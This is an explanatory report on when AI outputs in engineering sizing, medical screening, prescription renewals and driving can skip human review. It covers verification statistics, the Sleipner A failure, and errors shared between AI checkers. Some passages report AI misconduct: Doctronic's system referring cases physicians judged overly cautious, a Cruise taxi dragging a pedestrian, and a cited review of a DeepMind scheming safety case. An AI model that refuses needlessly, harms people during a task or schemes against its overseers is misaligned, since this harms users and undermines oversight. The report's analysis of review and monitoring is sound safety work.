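| Breaker, larger unit | 25 A | 30 A | 30 A |
| Wire, both units | 12-gauge | 10-gauge (thicker) | 10-gauge (thicker) |
| Type of wire | Indoor cable | Suitable for wet locations | Suitable for wet locations |

For the larger unit, the tool's first answer paired a 25-amp breaker with a wire that, according to Gass and Lucietto, is generally limited to 20 amps. A current of 23 amps could overheat the wire without tripping the breaker. The tool also sometimes suggested breakers that would disconnect only one of the two live wires. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had assumed a typical house instead of this one. It corrected its mistakes after the designer pointed out the missing rule or condition.

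The case covers one house and an unnamed AI tool, and Gass and Lucietto didn't set out to measure accuracy. Their text and table give different breakers as the tool's first suggestion for the smaller unit. One of the designer's corrections may be mistaken. It added a 25% allowance to the manufacturer's minimum current, but US manufacturers normally include that allowance already. The thicker wire is safe either way, so the mistake would only have wasted copper.

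### Choosing a check for each step

If different steps fail in different ways, one rule for the whole job will check some steps too little and others too much. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes dividing engineering work into units and choosing one of five arrangements for each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Possible use in sizing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic admission | AI produces something, and a fixed test accepts or rejects it | AI draws a bracket, and software measures every hole |
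| Statistical admission | The firm accepts outputs that score above a threshold it has set using many checked cases | One type of bracket that the firm designs thousands of times |
| Human judgement | An authorised person decides with AI advice, or accepts or rejects an AI draft | An engineer decides what load the floor must carry |
| Retained conventional tool | Established software does the work without AI | A solver calculates the bending moment |
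| No AI | People usually do the work | An engineer inspects the wall that will support the beam |

Each of these guarantees something different, so Tan doesn't rank them from weak to strong. A sound deterministic test guarantees that whatever it accepts meets the written conditions. Human judgement guarantees only that the decision was made by someone with authority, who could still be wrong. Tan is right to keep authority separate from correctness, because reviewers often miss errors.

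The framework also requires a firm to plan what happens when an output fails its test. The firm might let the AI try again or give the job to an engineer. Until the firm has evidence that an arrangement works, it continues without AI. If an established tool already does a job and AI would add nothing useful, the firm keeps the tool. The firm therefore wouldn't use a language model to do the arithmetic for an ordinary beam.

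#### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre section of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, and divided the analysis into 17 units. In one unit, AI produced the geometry, which had to pass a deterministic test. Conventional tools handled six, including the stress calculation. The other ten relied on human judgement. In four of those, AI produced a draft or other material for Tan to accept or reject, and in the other six AI only gave advice.

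Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took about 40 seconds to write a program that drew the spar. A fixed checker ran the program and made 23 checks on the shape, with a tolerance of a thousandth of a millimetre for positions. Before the study, Tan had tested the checker on 15 deliberately altered designs, including one with a hole only 1 millimetre out of place, and it had rejected them all. Claude's first attempt passed all 23 checks. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program, and it would have had to pass the same checks.

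The stress results were less straightforward. A finite-element solver's answer should settle as it divides the structure into smaller pieces. Tan had decided in advance to count a stress result only if it changed by no more than 5% between the medium and fine divisions. In the spar's flange, the wide strip along its edge, the stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 26%.

Even the higher figure was only 53% of the permitted 469 megapascals, so a simple comparison would have passed the spar. Because the figure was still rising, the software marked it as unsettled and left the decision to Tan. The buckling results did settle, and the spar passed that test with a calculated buckling load at least 4.8 times the applied load, compared with a required ratio of 1.5.

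Tan later found that the stress in the middle of the flange had changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests the problem was limited to the ends. But one of the spar's stiffeners was also unsettled, and leaving out the areas near the flanges didn't fix that. Tan didn't use either finding to change the verdict.

The study shows that an engineer can put the framework into practice, but it is weak evidence about how well the framework works. Tan designed it, set the criteria, ran the analysis once and made all the human judgements. One accepted program doesn't show how often Claude would succeed, and Tan had no ordinary design process against which to compare speed or errors. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe.

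The checks were also less independent than a reader might assume from the number 23. AI had supplied the starting values for the geometry specification and helped draft the acceptance criteria, and Tan had approved both. The checker could confirm that Claude drew the specified shape, but only Tan had judged whether it was the right shape.

### When the specification is wrong

The requirement is that the beam safely holds up whatever the client puts in the room. The specification is a version of that requirement that software can test, such as "carry 20 kilonewtons per metre". The undersized beam meets the specification but can't safely hold up what the client puts in the room.

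Tan distinguishes two ways a passing result can be misleading. The checker may not test the specification correctly, or the specification may not capture the requirement. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a checker is correct, but they usually can't prove that a specification is right, because the requirement is in ordinary language and depends on facts about the world. A manager's approval of a specification records a decision but doesn't make the load correct.

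This happened in Tan's own study. Calculated stress is often misleadingly high where a model holds a structure in place, so the approved rule excluded that end of the spar. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load entered, and the rule had no exception for it. Because Tan had fixed the rule before seeing the results, the gap led to an engineering decision instead of a convenient change to the rule.

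Tan also works out when AI with a perfect checker would produce better designs than a firm's existing process. The change in the share of designs that meet the real requirement is

*a* × (*q* − *g*).

Here *a* is the share of AI designs that the checker accepts, *q* is how often the existing process would have got those cases wrong, and *g* is how often an accepted design meets the specification but not the requirement. The formula assumes that rejected cases go to a fallback that is as good as the existing process.

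Suppose the checker accepts 80% of designs and engineers would have got 2% of those wrong. If the specification is wrong for 0.5% of the accepted designs, the share of all designs that are good rises by 1.2 percentage points. If it is wrong for 3%, the share falls by 0.8 points, even though the checker always applies the specification correctly.

The comparison must also use engineers' error rate on the designs the checker accepts. If those are mostly easy, engineers might have got only 0.2% of them wrong, and a specification that is wrong 0.5% of the time would then make the results worse. *g* is very hard to measure, because someone has to discover the wrong specifications before counting them. The formula also needs many similar cases, so it doesn't apply to a single unusual structure.

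### The loss of Sleipner A

In 1991 a Norwegian company lost a huge concrete structure after its engineers relied on an incorrect calculation. The software was a conventional finite-element program, so the case also shows that validated software can produce dangerous results when a structure is modeled poorly.

Norwegian Contractors was building the base of the Sleipner A gas platform for Statoil, the state oil company. On 23 August, workers were lowering the floating base in a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when a wall failed and water rushed in. The base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board got off safely, but the total loss was about $700 million.

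Statoil's investigators found that the designers' model, which divided the structure into 23,000 elements, gave incorrect forces in the area that failed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The calculated shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next, were 53% of the correct values. The designers had also arranged the steel reinforcement badly. The investigators concluded that correct forces alone wouldn't have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed a separate analysis. A second run of the same model would have missed both problems.

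Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that the software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads and identified the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. But it underestimated the force on the wall and overestimated the wall's strength, so it never flagged the part that failed. The engineers were relying on the software they were checking to select what they reviewed. An expensive formal quality-assurance process also missed the error.

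Statoil's investigators criticised how few independent evaluations were done and said the designers had sized components by computer without enough control of each step. Collins and colleagues recommend always making simple hand calculations, which can provide most of the important numbers even for a complex structure. This advice also applies to AI tools, because a rough calculation of the forces doesn't depend on the software's model or its list of critical places.

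#### Cost pressure and hindsight

Commercial pressure had affected the checking. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reports that after oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, Statoil wanted its staff to spend fewer hours on quality assurance than on earlier platforms. It gave more of the responsibility to Norwegian Contractors. Statoil also hired an outside firm, Veritec, to verify the design, but chose which documents Veritec would examine. Nobody can show that more hours would have exposed the error, but Statoil reduced its own checking on the first platform of this type for which Norwegian Contractors did the main structural analysis itself.

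Wackers disputes the investigators' claim that the designers made fundamental errors. The model contained distorted elements, which can make results less accurate, but no rule banned them, and engineers had approved similar ones on an earlier platform. Veritec raised concerns about irregular elements, and consultants then reviewed them all. The team corrected some but left the ones in the wall that later failed, because they seemed harmless. Wackers argues that the mistake became obvious only after the platform sank.

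This explains well why competent engineers accepted the model, but the forces were still wrong. If anything, it strengthens the argument for a routine independent calculation, because engineers who check only when something looks suspicious won't catch a faulty model that looks normal.

The designers also gave up a margin of safety, partly because they trusted the results. Two engineers recalled a proposal to put at least some reinforcement at every level of the walls, whatever the calculations showed, but the team rejected it. Wackers attributes the rejection to the extra cost and weight, the lack of space and the team's confidence in the software. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the designers had extended the reinforcement from just below the failure further up the wall. That would probably have been enough for the planned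 test.

Statoil needed a replacement quickly, and fixing the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the new base by hand, using methods from 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, builders had finished most of the base.

### Who must check a design

US nuclear rules require the kind of separate check that could have caught the miscalculated forces on Sleipner A. Appendix B, which *Design Control* by Lara, Tifft and colleagues reproduces for nuclear inspectors, requires people other than the original designers to verify a safety-related design. It also requires plants to carry the basis of a design correctly into drawings and instructions, and to apply controls to on-site changes comparable to those for the original design. If a crew has to move the pump bracket 10 centimetres to avoid a pipe, the original approval no longer shows that the bracket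 is strong enough.

The US Energy Department's *Configuration Management* (2003), a standard for its own nuclear facilities, is more explicit about inputs. The verifier must check the calculations and also confirm that the designers identified the inputs and constraints correctly. For the beam, the verifier would have to find out what the client will keep in the room as well as recalculate the bending moment.

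Appendix B doesn't specify who counts as the original designer when AI chooses the size. The safest reading is that the designer is the engineer who set up the tool and accepted its inputs, so a different person has to verify the result. If the AI counted as the designer, an engineer who entered the wrong load could also approve the design. A second AI system wouldn't meet the requirement on its own, because the rule requires verification by "individuals or groups". The rule therefore hardly allows safety-related components to be sized without review, although the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation by hand.

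For ordinary buildings in the United States, the main safeguard is usually a licensed engineer's duty of responsible charge. An engineer who signs a design must have had real control over the work and is answerable for it. Two engineers at the consulting firm IMEG write in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design* that using AI does not change this responsibility. They cite the US professional engineers' code of ethics and advise firms to verify the accuracy and source of AI output and leave final design decisions to people.

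The advice is sensible, but it comes from one firm and doesn't specify how thorough the verification should be. Legal responsibility gives the engineer a reason to look for errors, but not the time or independent information needed to find them.

Responsible charge also doesn't require engineers to repeat every calculation. They have relied on software for decades without redoing its arithmetic, and stopping wouldn't make anyone safer. But an engineer can't responsibly use software without finding out what assumptions are built into it and whether they fit the job.

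### The case for unreviewed sizing

Builders already size some beams without an engineer checking each one, by looking up the span in a table that engineers worked out in advance. A sizing tool with narrow enough limits could work the same way.

Suppose a tool covers only house floors, with spans from 2 to 6 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, five types of floor and three distances between beams, which gives 615 possible sets of inputs. The tool uses fixed code, always rounds up to the next standard beam, rejects inputs outside its limits, and includes the safety factors in the design code. At $150 per check, engineers could check every answer once for about $92,000, whereas reviewing 10,000 sizes a year would cost $1.5 million annually. After the one-time check, an engineer who reviewed the answer for a 4.2-metre span would be repeating earlier work.

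This is a convincing argument for leaving the calculation and selection unreviewed. Skipping review could be safer than checking each size, because a tired engineer may miss errors or introduce new ones. Similarly, nobody in Tan's study repeated the established solver's calculations by hand, though Tan did judge whether the model was adequate.

Unreviewed sizes are also reasonable early in a project, because engineers will recalculate everything later. IMEG has built a tool that compares column spacings, floor thicknesses and frame types before the design is settled. A wrong early estimate may lead the client to choose a more expensive layout, but it shouldn't reach the finished building unless someone copies it into the final design.

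The argument doesn't apply to the loads. A limit on the tool's inputs would stop someone from entering 300 kilonewtons per metre by mistake, but it wouldn't catch 20 entered in place of 30, because both are ordinary values. A safety factor of 1.5 on the load would let the beam just carry the archive, with no margin left for any other error, such as a badly made connection. The inputs also don't show whether the wall under the beam is crumbling.

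If builders describe the job in their own words and a language model chooses one of the 615 rows, there is another gap, because the engineers checked the rows but not the model's choice. The tool could show the span, floor type and spacing and ask the builder to confirm them. The builder can measure the span but may not know about an unusual load, such as a large aquarium the owner plans to install.

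Margins are also easy to lose once a firm trusts the software. Collins and colleagues note that Sleipner A's designers specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500, which suggests how precise they believed their methods were. They had good reason to save weight, because the base had to float. A sizing tool's vendor might cut margins for a purely commercial reason, such as advertising how much steel its customers save. If it removes the spare strength that made unreviewed sizing reasonable, the decision to drop review is no longer justified.

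An engineer's time is often best spent checking the inputs, because with a validated calculator most of the remaining dangerous errors are likely to be in the loads, dimensions and choice of rules. Suppose an engineer spends $40 of time comparing the span and load with the drawings and the client's plans, and catches 80% of the errors. That would prevent $800 of the $1,000 in expected harm per size. The full review in the earlier example cost $150 and prevented $600. These figures are invented, but a short check of the inputs can easily be worth more than a long check of the arithmetic.

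Checking the inputs isn't enough for an unusual structure, or one with little spare strength, because deciding how to model the structure is difficult. An engineer should make a separate rough calculation for the parts whose failure would do the most harm, and choose those parts without relying on the software's list.

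## How much evidence it takes to drop review

An office that sizes 500 beams and other members a year might go a whole year without finding a mistake by its sizing tool. Its manager could reasonably ask why the office still pays for reviews. A clean year is some evidence that the tool is reliable, but weaker evidence than most people would expect.

### The zero-failure bound

If the tool gets a share *p* of its sizes wrong and errors are independent, the chance of *n* sizes in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the office would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 sizes without an error, so a clean year makes that rate implausible. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* as the highest error rate that is still plausible. Tan describes this as part of what it takes to accept AI output on statistical grounds.

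| Sizes without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Time at 500 sizes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 1 year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 years |

The tool in the earlier example got one size in 500 dangerously wrong. A year with no such errors couldn't rule out an error rate three times as high. The tool's true error rate may also be far below the upper limit, but the office's record can't prove it. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the office would then need about 47,000 sizes to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

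The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every error. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*), and the office needs 50,000 sizes, or 100 years of work. If they catch 5%, the office needs 600,000 sizes.

Cases that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases. If the tool reads the floor load once for each building, a wrong load affects every beam in that building. An office that has sized 30,000 beams in 300 buildings has tested how the tool reads loads only 300 times, so up to 1% of buildings could have the wrong load.

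A clean record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. Years of sizing beams for houses are little evidence of how well a model sizes them for warehouses. A new version of the model can restart the count, so an office that sizes 500 members a year and accepts a new version every year would never get its upper limit on the error rate below 0.6%.

An office with good archives could collect evidence faster by running 30,000 finished designs through the tool in a few days. The results would be reliable only if the old answers are right, the model didn't see them in training, and the old buildings resemble future ones. A vendor could also pool results from many customers, although it has a commercial reason to undercount errors.

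A second check can further reduce the evidence needed. An office that finds no errors in 3,000 carefully checked sizes can put the tool's error rate below 1 in 1,000. If it then plants 30 errors and an independent check catches them all, the check probably misses fewer than one in ten. Together, these results suggest that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sizes are wrong and get past the check. Gathering this evidence takes six years of ordinary work instead of 60, but the conclusion depends on the check catching the tool's real errors as well as it caught the planted ones.

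### Selective automation

With selective automation, an office can drop review for only some cases. The tool gives each output a confidence score. Outputs above a threshold skip review, and a person reviews the rest. Statisticians call the share of outputs that skip review the coverage, and the error rate among those outputs the selective risk.

The office needs cases with known answers to set the threshold. It might use 10,000 old designs to choose a threshold and another 10,000 to test it. If 6,000 of the second group score above the threshold and none of them is wrong, the coverage is 60% and the selective risk is probably below 1 in 2,000. The second group has to be new, because an office that tries many thresholds on the same designs may pick one that did well by chance. Tan describes methods that correct for this and keep the selective risk below a chosen target with a stated confidence.

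The target applies to the average across all accepted cases, not to each kind of case. If 1% of the accepted beams carry unusual loads, and the tool gets 5% of those wrong and all the others right, its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the office's target.

The method also works only if wrong answers tend to score lower, which may not be true of a misread span. A threshold so strict that almost nothing passes keeps the risk low but saves almost no work, so Tan also requires a minimum coverage.

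### AI checking AI

A second AI model costs far less than an engineer, so a firm may want to skip review whenever two models agree. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they made unrelated mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes.

The researchers used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

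Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes, but models from different companies shared them too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, though neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also shared more errors, so as AI improves, a second model's opinion may become less independent.

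In an invented example, a tool is wrong on 1% of 100,000 cases, so it makes 1,000 errors. A second model with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes would also be wrong on about 10 of those. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, the second model might be wrong on 300 of the 1,000 and give the same wrong answer on 180. Requiring the two models to agree would still catch 82% of the errors, but it would miss at least 18 times as many as a firm would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

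Exam questions may exaggerate the problem, because they often include a tempting wrong option that would fool people too. The study also measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often a second model would miss the first one's error. Kim and colleagues did test one form of checking directly, by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking a grader against known answers before relying on it.

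Disagreement between models is a good reason to send a case to a person, but agreement is a reason to skip review only if the firm has measured how often the agreed answer is wrong. A checker helps more when it uses a different method and different data from the AI, such as a solver that takes the span from the architect's digital model. A second language model that reads the same blurred scan uses the same method and the same data as the first.

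### Where regulators have allowed unreviewed action

#### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

The task is narrow. The system examines photographs from one model of camera, and only of adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease it screens for. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, staff retake them or refer the patient.

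Before approval, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people in primary-care clinics. They compared its results with specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with usable results, the system caught 87% of those who needed a referral and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't. The minimums, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

The FDA therefore accepted a system that misses about one case in eight. This was reasonable because the disease usually develops slowly, a missed case can be caught at the next test, and many patients would otherwise not be tested. In a 2024 randomised trial with 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test at a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. The trial is evidence that the AI test improves access to screening, but not that it improves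 accuracy.

#### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. This is selective automation, because ChestLink issues a report only when it is highly confident that an image shows nothing abnormal, and radiologists read all the others. Oxipit said its pilot sites had processed more than 500,000 images before certification.

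In a 2023 study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal images, whereas the hospitals' original reports had caught about 72%. It cleared 130 images, but 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

ChestLink detected 99.1% of abnormal images, but 7.7% of the images it cleared (10 of 130) were abnormal. This selective risk was high because 72% of these patients had an abnormal image. If only 10% had, and ChestLink's accuracy on normal and abnormal images stayed the same, about 0.4% of its cleared images would be abnormal. A hospital that relied on another hospital's selective risk could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20.

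ChestLink also saved little work, since it cleared fewer than one image in ten. A lower threshold for clearing images would save more. But in a later study of a different product, Plesner and colleagues found that when the AI missed about as many abnormal images as radiologists did, its misses were more often serious, which an error count alone would not have shown.

#### Driverless taxis

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. Waymo drove millions of miles with safety drivers before offering driverless rides. Its taxis operate only in areas the company has mapped. When the software can't determine how to proceed, the car can stop or signal remote staff for advice.

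Waymo's cars drove 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. They had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is too large for small adjustments to remove.

Deaths are harder to measure because they are rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. That is the zero-failure bound applied to the US rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

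Good averages can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The fallback can fail as well. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was supposed to be the safe response, and dragged the person about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks.

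#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for a year, on conditions set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

The AI can renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose. Doctronic limited the list to 191 common drugs and left out narcotics, stimulants, injectables and antibiotics for short illnesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The list in the agreement still includes drugs that can do serious harm in the wrong patient, such as the blood thinner apixaban.

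Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software then checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The database is a useful independent check because its records don't come from the patient or the AI. Doctronic also uses a second language model to judge every conversation, but that model could make the same mistakes as the first.

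The evidence before approval was thin. Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Those patients had new complaints and weren't renewing a prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence limited and noted that no independent evaluation was planned. Utah has since started one, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to its medical licensing board.

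The agreement removes review in three stages.

| Stage | What physicians review | Upper limit on the error rate if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both stages |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Accounts of the stages differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the first stage covers 250 renewals per drug class, which would be stronger evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, which would be weaker evidence.

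The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. The state can end the pilot at any time, but no particular result would require it to keep the AI in the first stage.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This way of counting favours the AI, because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so nobody rechecked renewals that the first had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic.

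TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, and that physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The state said it welcomed the caution and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the earlier agreement rate wouldn't apply to the newly approved cases, because they would be ones the AI had previously considered doubtful.

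About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

Doctors' organisations object to the plan itself. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Overlooking that decline would resemble the search tool's missing crack report, because the renewal would look correct. The Utah Department of Commerce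 (2026) replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly and monitors the pilots closely.

So far, Utah has been more cautious than its agreement required. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot was then about seven months old and still in its first stage, so its results come from AI with human review, not AI alone.

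The programme is nevertheless growing. By October it included pilots by four companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), and the state has told the licensing board about roughly 40 new proposals. One of the four companies, Legion, uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These fixed rules are easier to test than a general instruction to refer complicated cases, but they work only if the AI recognises when they apply.

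### A refusal in aviation

Airliners need two pilots at the controls, so long flights carry a third or fourth to let the others rest. Airbus and Dassault proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long flights. The industry argued that cruise is the quietest part of a flight, that automation already does most of the flying, and that new systems could detect a pilot's collapse and keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot returned.

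A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two pilots in current cockpits. The lone pilot might fall ill, doze off or make mistakes that nobody else was there to notice, and a trip to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot might also be groggy for several minutes after being woken for an emergency that required quick decisions.

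EASA found that the idea's supporters hadn't shown it to be safe enough, not that it was dangerous. This would be very hard to show from experience. European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic system failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating such a rate would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or decades of flying by every airliner in the world.

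Other safety limits assume two pilots. Aviation doctors have traditionally tolerated about a 1% yearly risk that a pilot will suddenly become incapacitated, because a colleague can take over. Without that colleague, the 1% limit would need a new justification.

### What the approved cases have in common

Each approved AI system has a narrow task. The eye test checks for only some eye diseases, and ChestLink never describes an abnormality. Each task also produces many similar cases, so developers can measure errors in months or years instead of centuries, and the company or regulator can keep measuring them after approval. The systems differ more in how well people can recognise a mistake and in what happens when the AI's output is uncertain.

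| Case | How people find out whether the AI was right | Where doubtful cases go |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Specialists grade more detailed images | An eye specialist |
| Normal chest X-rays | Radiologists read the image again | A radiologist |
| Driverless taxis | Crashes, traffic violations and recordings | The car stops or asks remote staff |
| Prescription renewals | Physicians judge the case, but sometimes disagree | A physician |
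| One pilot in cruise (not approved) | Accidents too rare to count | A pilot who may be asleep |

Utah's pilot is the weakest of the four on this comparison. Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of whether a renewal was right. According to the state's presentation, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that agreement can't show whether the AI is much better or much worse than physicians at catching rare, serious problems. It would be better to follow patients for several months and count harmful drug reactions and missed changes in treatment.

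These features make it possible to gather good evidence, but they don't guarantee a good result. Cruise had a fallback and plenty of cases but still lost its permits.

The sizing tool's calculation also has a right answer, and an office can restrict the tool to ordinary beams. But a single office has too few cases to justify dropping review, and monitoring finished buildings would reveal errors far too late, so the office would have to compare the tool's sizes with separate calculations. The search tool may handle far more requests, but finding out whether it missed a record takes another search.

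### Removing review in stages

A firm that wants to drop review can do it gradually.

1. **Run in parallel.** Engineers size every beam without seeing the tool's answer, then compare the two. This measures the tool's errors without automation bias, but saves no time.
2. **Review everything.** The tool sizes each beam, and an engineer checks it before anyone uses it. The office plants errors to measure how many the engineer catches.
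3. **Review a sample.** Engineers check a random share, plus every beam whose failure could kill someone. The rest go ahead unreviewed.
4. **Restore review if necessary.** If errors exceed a limit set in advance, the office returns to reviewing everything until it finds the cause.

Utah's agreement begins at the second stage. It has no parallel run in which physicians decide on renewals before seeing the AI's recommendation, so some of the 91% agreement rate may reflect automation bias. Its middle stage, in which physicians check every renewal afterwards, is useful when someone can still reverse a mistake by calling the patient or the pharmacy. For beams, the equivalent check would have to happen before construction.

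Sampling works much better for a large operation than for a small one. A company that handles 100,000 renewals a month and samples 5% of them will review 5,000. If its error rate rises to 1 in 100, the sample will contain about 50 errors within a month, although about 1,000 wrong renewals will have gone out. An office that sizes 500 structural members a year and samples 10% will review 50. At the same error rate, one wrong size would appear in the sample every two years on average, and about 10 would have reached drawings in that time.

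The limit for restoring review involves a similar compromise. An office with a target of 1 error in 10,000 might return to full review after finding two errors in 1,000 sampled sizes. If the tool is meeting its target, this will happen by chance about 0.5% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 1 in 100, the rule will almost certainly catch it, but if the rate has risen tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the rule will catch it about 26% of the time. Acting on a single error would raise that to 63%, but would also cause a false alarm about 10% of the time when the tool is meeting its target. The false alarms are probably worth it when an error could kill someone.

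The firm should set this limit before it sees the results, since a manager who already counts on the savings can explain away almost any error. AI developers face the same temptation when they write safety cases for their own systems, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken these arguments. It recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The case for the sizing tool might become invalid after one wrong span in the sample, a new version of the model, or a type of building that the office hasn't tested.

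A firm can restore review only if it still has people who can do it. An office that samples 10% of its sizes needs perhaps a tenth of its former reviewing time, and it will be tempted to give the other engineers different work. When the limit is crossed, the office will need ten times as many hours of review. It can arrange for another firm to help, or stop work until the reviewers catch up. If its contracts don't allow for that delay, the office will be under pressure to keep using the tool after the evidence no longer supports it.
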